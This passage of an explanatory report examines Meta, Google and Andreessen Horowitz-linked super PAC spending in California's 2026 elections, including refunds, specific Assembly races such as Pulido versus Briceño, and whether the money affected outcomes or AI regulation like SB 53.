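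Leading the Future is a separate network of political committees funded by several donors. It announced its plans on August 25, the day before Meta's announcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025).

| | Meta's California super PAC | American Technology Excellence Project | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Meta | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale, Perplexity |
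| Amount promised at launch | Tens of millions | Tens of millions | More than $100 million |
| Elections | California state offices | State offices across the country | State and federal offices |
| Leaders at launch | Rice and Maurer, according to Politico | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he and his wife made the pledge personally. The Tech Oversight Project was wrong to call the network "OpenAI's dark money group", because OpenAI was not among the announced donors and "dark money" normally means the donors are secret.

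Like Meta, Leading the Future planned to work in California, which the network chose as one of its first four states, along with New York, Illinois and Ohio, according to Particle News' *AI backers launch $100 million election drive as Meta forms California PAC*. Haworth guessed that the other companies had not invited Meta because Zuckerberg had been trying to hire away their researchers. Leading the Future did not answer when Nguyen asked whether it had invited Meta.

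### The $200 million figure

The New York Times reported in September, in the article that the Hawaii Tribune-Herald republished, that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to two super PACs in August. That is more than the two companies are known to have promised.

Telecomlive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley* puts the total for the two super PACs at "up to $200 million", made up of $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million from the Brockmans and tens of millions from Meta. The Times sentence left out "up to" and credited the Brockmans' share to the two companies. If Andreessen Horowitz pledged $50 million, Meta would have had to pledge $150 million for the Times sentence to be true, and it never announced that much. "Tens of millions" can reasonably mean at most a little under $100 million.

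## What the money did in the 2026 elections

Meta put $65 million into its two super PACs in 2025, including $20 million for California, and took $25 million back the following summer. In California's legislative races, it also worked through California Leads, a separate committee it funded jointly with Google.

### From two super PACs to four

The California super PAC received $20 million in July 2025. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million on September 24, the day after its launch, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *California*, part of a database of political organisations. The two amounts add up to the $65 million that AllSides reported in early February 2026 in *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*.

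Later reports, including *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), describe the same $65 million as spread across four super PACs. The two additions are Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. The American Technology Excellence Project funds both, according to *Meta Launches 65 Million Campaign Blitz to Reshape State AI Regulation*, so adding their budgets to the $65 million would count some of it twice. Meta now names all four on its political activity page, where it previously named two.

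Besides the $65 million, Meta gave $5 million to California Leads, $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties in 2025, Piedmont Exedra reported. It made another 34 payments, worth $1,245,000, to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom. Newsom's spokesperson said such payments do not influence state decisions. Including lobbying, Meta's California total for the year was nearly $30 million.

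### The candidates

Meta's California super PAC spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to Anastasakos's summary of a New York Times report of October 16, 2026. Becerra, a former state attorney general and US health secretary, was not in the Legislature when it voted on SB 53.

Meta's $1.2 million was small for a governor's race. Becerra's own campaign had raised $40.0 million by October 26, according to KQED (2026). The top donors to a committee that unions and community health groups set up for him gave another $14.05 million, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026), the state's campaign finance regulator. With so much other money supporting Becerra, his result is weak evidence about Meta's influence.

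The super PAC also gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing that had nothing to do with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the campaign $500,000 and Airbnb gave $1 million, so the super PAC's donation looks more like ordinary corporate giving than a personal project of Zuckerberg's.

California Leads spent far more on legislative races. It spent $17 million on moderate Democrats running against more left-leaning ones, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), a CalMatters article published six days after the election. Meta and Google each gave the committee $5 million in 2025, and its only other donor that year was SV Angel, a venture capital firm. It had about $9.5 million at the end of 2025, so it must have raised several million more in 2026. Meta and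 Google were still its main funders.

The table lists candidates whom Meta-funded committees supported. The California Leads amounts come from Firstenberg's report *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* and do not include later spending. The Phoenix Project, a group critical of tech money in politics, published the report after the June primary.

| Candidate | Seat | Committee | Reported support |
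|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra | Governor | Meta's California super PAC | About $1.2 million |
| Andrae Gonzales | Assembly, Bakersfield | California Leads | More than $1.66 million |
| Mark Pulido | Assembly District 67 | California Leads | More than $1.25 million |
| David Penaloza | Assembly District 68 | California Leads | More than $820,000 |
| Annalisa Perea | Assembly, Fresno | A Meta-funded committee | No amount given |

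Firstenberg's statement that California Leads mostly put money into "candidate coffers" can't be literally right, because these sums are many times the contribution limit.

The four Assembly candidates all sat on city councils, so none had voted on SB 53 or any other state AI bill. Meta and Google were therefore betting on how they would vote. Pulido won his seat in November, and so did Perea, whom Wolffe's *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026) describes as an assemblymember-elect.

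Meta's money also reached candidates indirectly. The FPPC reports that Meta is one of the two top donors to the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee. That committee gave $75,000 to a group supporting Penaloza and $100,000 to one supporting Sara Deen in Assembly District 66. The state teachers' union also funded the pro-Deen group. The $100,000 is weak evidence that Meta itself backed Deen, since the medical association has its own reasons for choosing whom to support.

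### The Pulido race

The most striking result was in District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. The California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed Ada Briceño, a labour leader. In April, she was well ahead of Pulido, her closest Democratic rival, in her internal polling.

Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido, Wolffe reported. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. In California the top two finishers in a primary advance to November, whatever their party. Briceño did not advance, which she attributed entirely to the money.

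The companies' share is easy to exaggerate, since California Leads' reported $1.25 million is only about a seventh of the $9.2 million. Grow California spent the most, according to Voice of OC (2026), and its money came mainly from Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Grow California paid for more than $1.4 million of advertising against Briceño, by Firstenberg's count.

### SB 53 in the advertising

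SB 53 does not appear to have featured in the advertisements. Firstenberg writes that both committees carefully kept the tech industry, and especially AI, out of their messages to voters. California Leads' advertisements for Gonzales used testimonials from a union electrician and other working people, and Grow California's advertisements for Pulido took a similar approach. The candidates talked about housing, education and the cost of living.

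AI did divide some of the candidates. Briceño and Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana councilwoman running in District 68, had both called for regulating it, and Grow California spent more than $1 million against each of them. Voters would not have learned from the advertising that AI regulation was one of the funders' concerns, so a win for Pulido is poor evidence that his district wanted lighter rules on AI.

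### The refunds

The New York Times also reported that Meta had taken some of its money back. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million in two payments in July and August 2026, and the California super PAC returned $3 million in August. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain further, according to Anastasakos.

| | Meta paid in | Refunded | Left |
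|---|---|---|---|
| California super PAC | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

(The $17 million left to the California super PAC matches California Leads' spending only by coincidence.)

Meta cut its national effort almost in half but its California effort by only 15%. One possible reason for the cuts is that California had already held its primary by August. In a heavily Democratic district, the primary is often where outside money can do most to decide which Democrat wins. Or Meta may have wanted less attention as the election approached. Greg Brockman also reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, but nobody has shown that the two decisions had the same cause.

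### Google's spending

Google's main reported contribution was the $5 million it gave California Leads in 2025, the same amount Meta gave. The amount the committee went on to spend suggests that Google may have given more in 2026. Outside California Leads, Meta gave much more than Google. ProPublica's database shows that Meta gave political organisations $46 million over about two years, while Google gave $1 million. Those totals leave out groups that report only to a state, so they miss much of what both companies did in California.

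Piedmont Exedra reported that Google also paid $10,000 to a nonprofit in June 2025 at the request of Scott Wiener, who was then steering SB 53 through the Legislature. State law requires officials to disclose such requests. The payment was tiny compared with either company's spending, and it's hard to infer anything about SB 53 from it.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin spent far more, but from his own money. He is a top donor to Building a Better California, which put $158.5 million into a campaign against Proposition 40, a one-time tax on certain wealthy people. He also helped fund the outside effort for San José Mayor Matt Mahan in the governor's primary.

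Industry advocates say the spending was meant to protect innovation from overregulation, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Meta gave much the same reason when it launched its super PAC. The industry was also fighting bills on data centres in 2026, so AI safety was only part of what the companies had at stake.

### The charge of buying the Legislature

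In an analysis for CalMatters, Johnson and Kimelman found that Google, Meta and other tech interests supplied at least 20% of all contributions to outside groups in the legislative races. Tech money wholly or partly funded five of the ten biggest-spending committees. Total spending on the races had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024.

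After the election, Wolffe reported that just two committees, Grow California ($24 million) and California Leads ($17 million), made 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races. The earlier, lower figure was a minimum share of money coming in, while this one is a share of money spent. If Meta supplied about half of California Leads' budget, as it did in 2025, its money would account for about 6% of all independent expenditures on these races.

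Briceño told Voice of OC in May that the companies were "obviously trying to buy our seat". The CalMatters opinion article *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026) accused wealthy donors of handpicking legislators. Jeremy Mack, the Phoenix Project's director, argued that helping to choose a legislator costs a company less than fighting a hostile one for years.

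The industry replies that tech companies advocate for themselves like any other interest group. This argument has considerable merit. Unions and their allies put $2.455 million into a committee for Lopez, more than twice what the main business committee for Penaloza raised. The California Teachers Association spent $60.5 million on a single ballot measure, Proposition 3, which extends a tax on high incomes to fund schools and healthcare.

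"Buying" also implies an exchange, and no one has produced evidence that a candidate promised Meta or Google a vote. The critics have a stronger case about the advertising. Unlike a teachers' union campaigning for school funding, California Leads didn't tell voters what it wanted. Its advertisements were about other things, and a voter would have had to look up its donors to guess why it cared about an Assembly seat in Bakersfield.

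### Whether the spending worked

*Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (Smith, 2026) called Big Tech the clear loser two days after the June primary, with ballots still uncounted. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* was somewhat less harsh, noting some victories for super PACs among many disappointments. But by Firstenberg's count, eleven of the twelve legislative candidates backed by Grow California and California Leads advanced from the primary.

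These accounts are compatible because they cover different races. In the governor's race, Mahan got nearly $22 million of outside advertising, CalMatters reported, and won less than 4% of the vote. That race already had well-known candidates and heavy spending on several sides. $1 million has much more effect in an Assembly primary, where few voters know any of the candidates.

Wolffe reported that at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in November, and that nearly all the candidates favoured by the new tech-backed super PACs won their races. That success rate is by itself weak evidence that the spending changed the results. Political analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* said the super PACs won mostly by boosting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. Many of those candidates might have won anyway, and a committee that studies polling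 before it spends will tend to pick people who are already doing well.

That objection is weaker where two Democrats were competing for the same safe seat. Pulido's race is the best evidence that the money mattered, because he trailed Briceño in April and then won more votes, even though Briceño had the party's endorsement. But the April lead comes from Briceño's own polling, and California Leads' contribution can't be separated from that of Grow California's much larger campaign.

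Jackie Elward's win in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, is the main counterexample. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent, while the top donors to the committees supporting her gave $1.575 million. Elward, a union-backed progressive, won after making the outside money a campaign issue. The super PAC's money did not come from Meta, though, and one race can't show how often campaigning against outside money would work.

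National results are a poor guide to California's. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a group that favours AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign. But Democrats did well across the country in 2026, and California's tech-backed committees had concentrated on Democrats. This helps explain both the losses elsewhere and the wins in California, so neither is much evidence of what voters thought of AI.

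Winning seats also does not necessarily change laws. SB 53 got 16 more votes in the Assembly than it needed, so it would still have passed comfortably if nine of its supporters had voted no. New members could matter more on closer bills or in committees, where a few votes can force amendments. Members elected in November will not face most of those votes until 2027.

Meta does not appear to have commented publicly on the results or announced what its super PACs will do next. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced his departure about two weeks before the election (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*), so someone else may make that decision. Larsen told the New York Times that he wants Grow California to stay involved for several election cycles.
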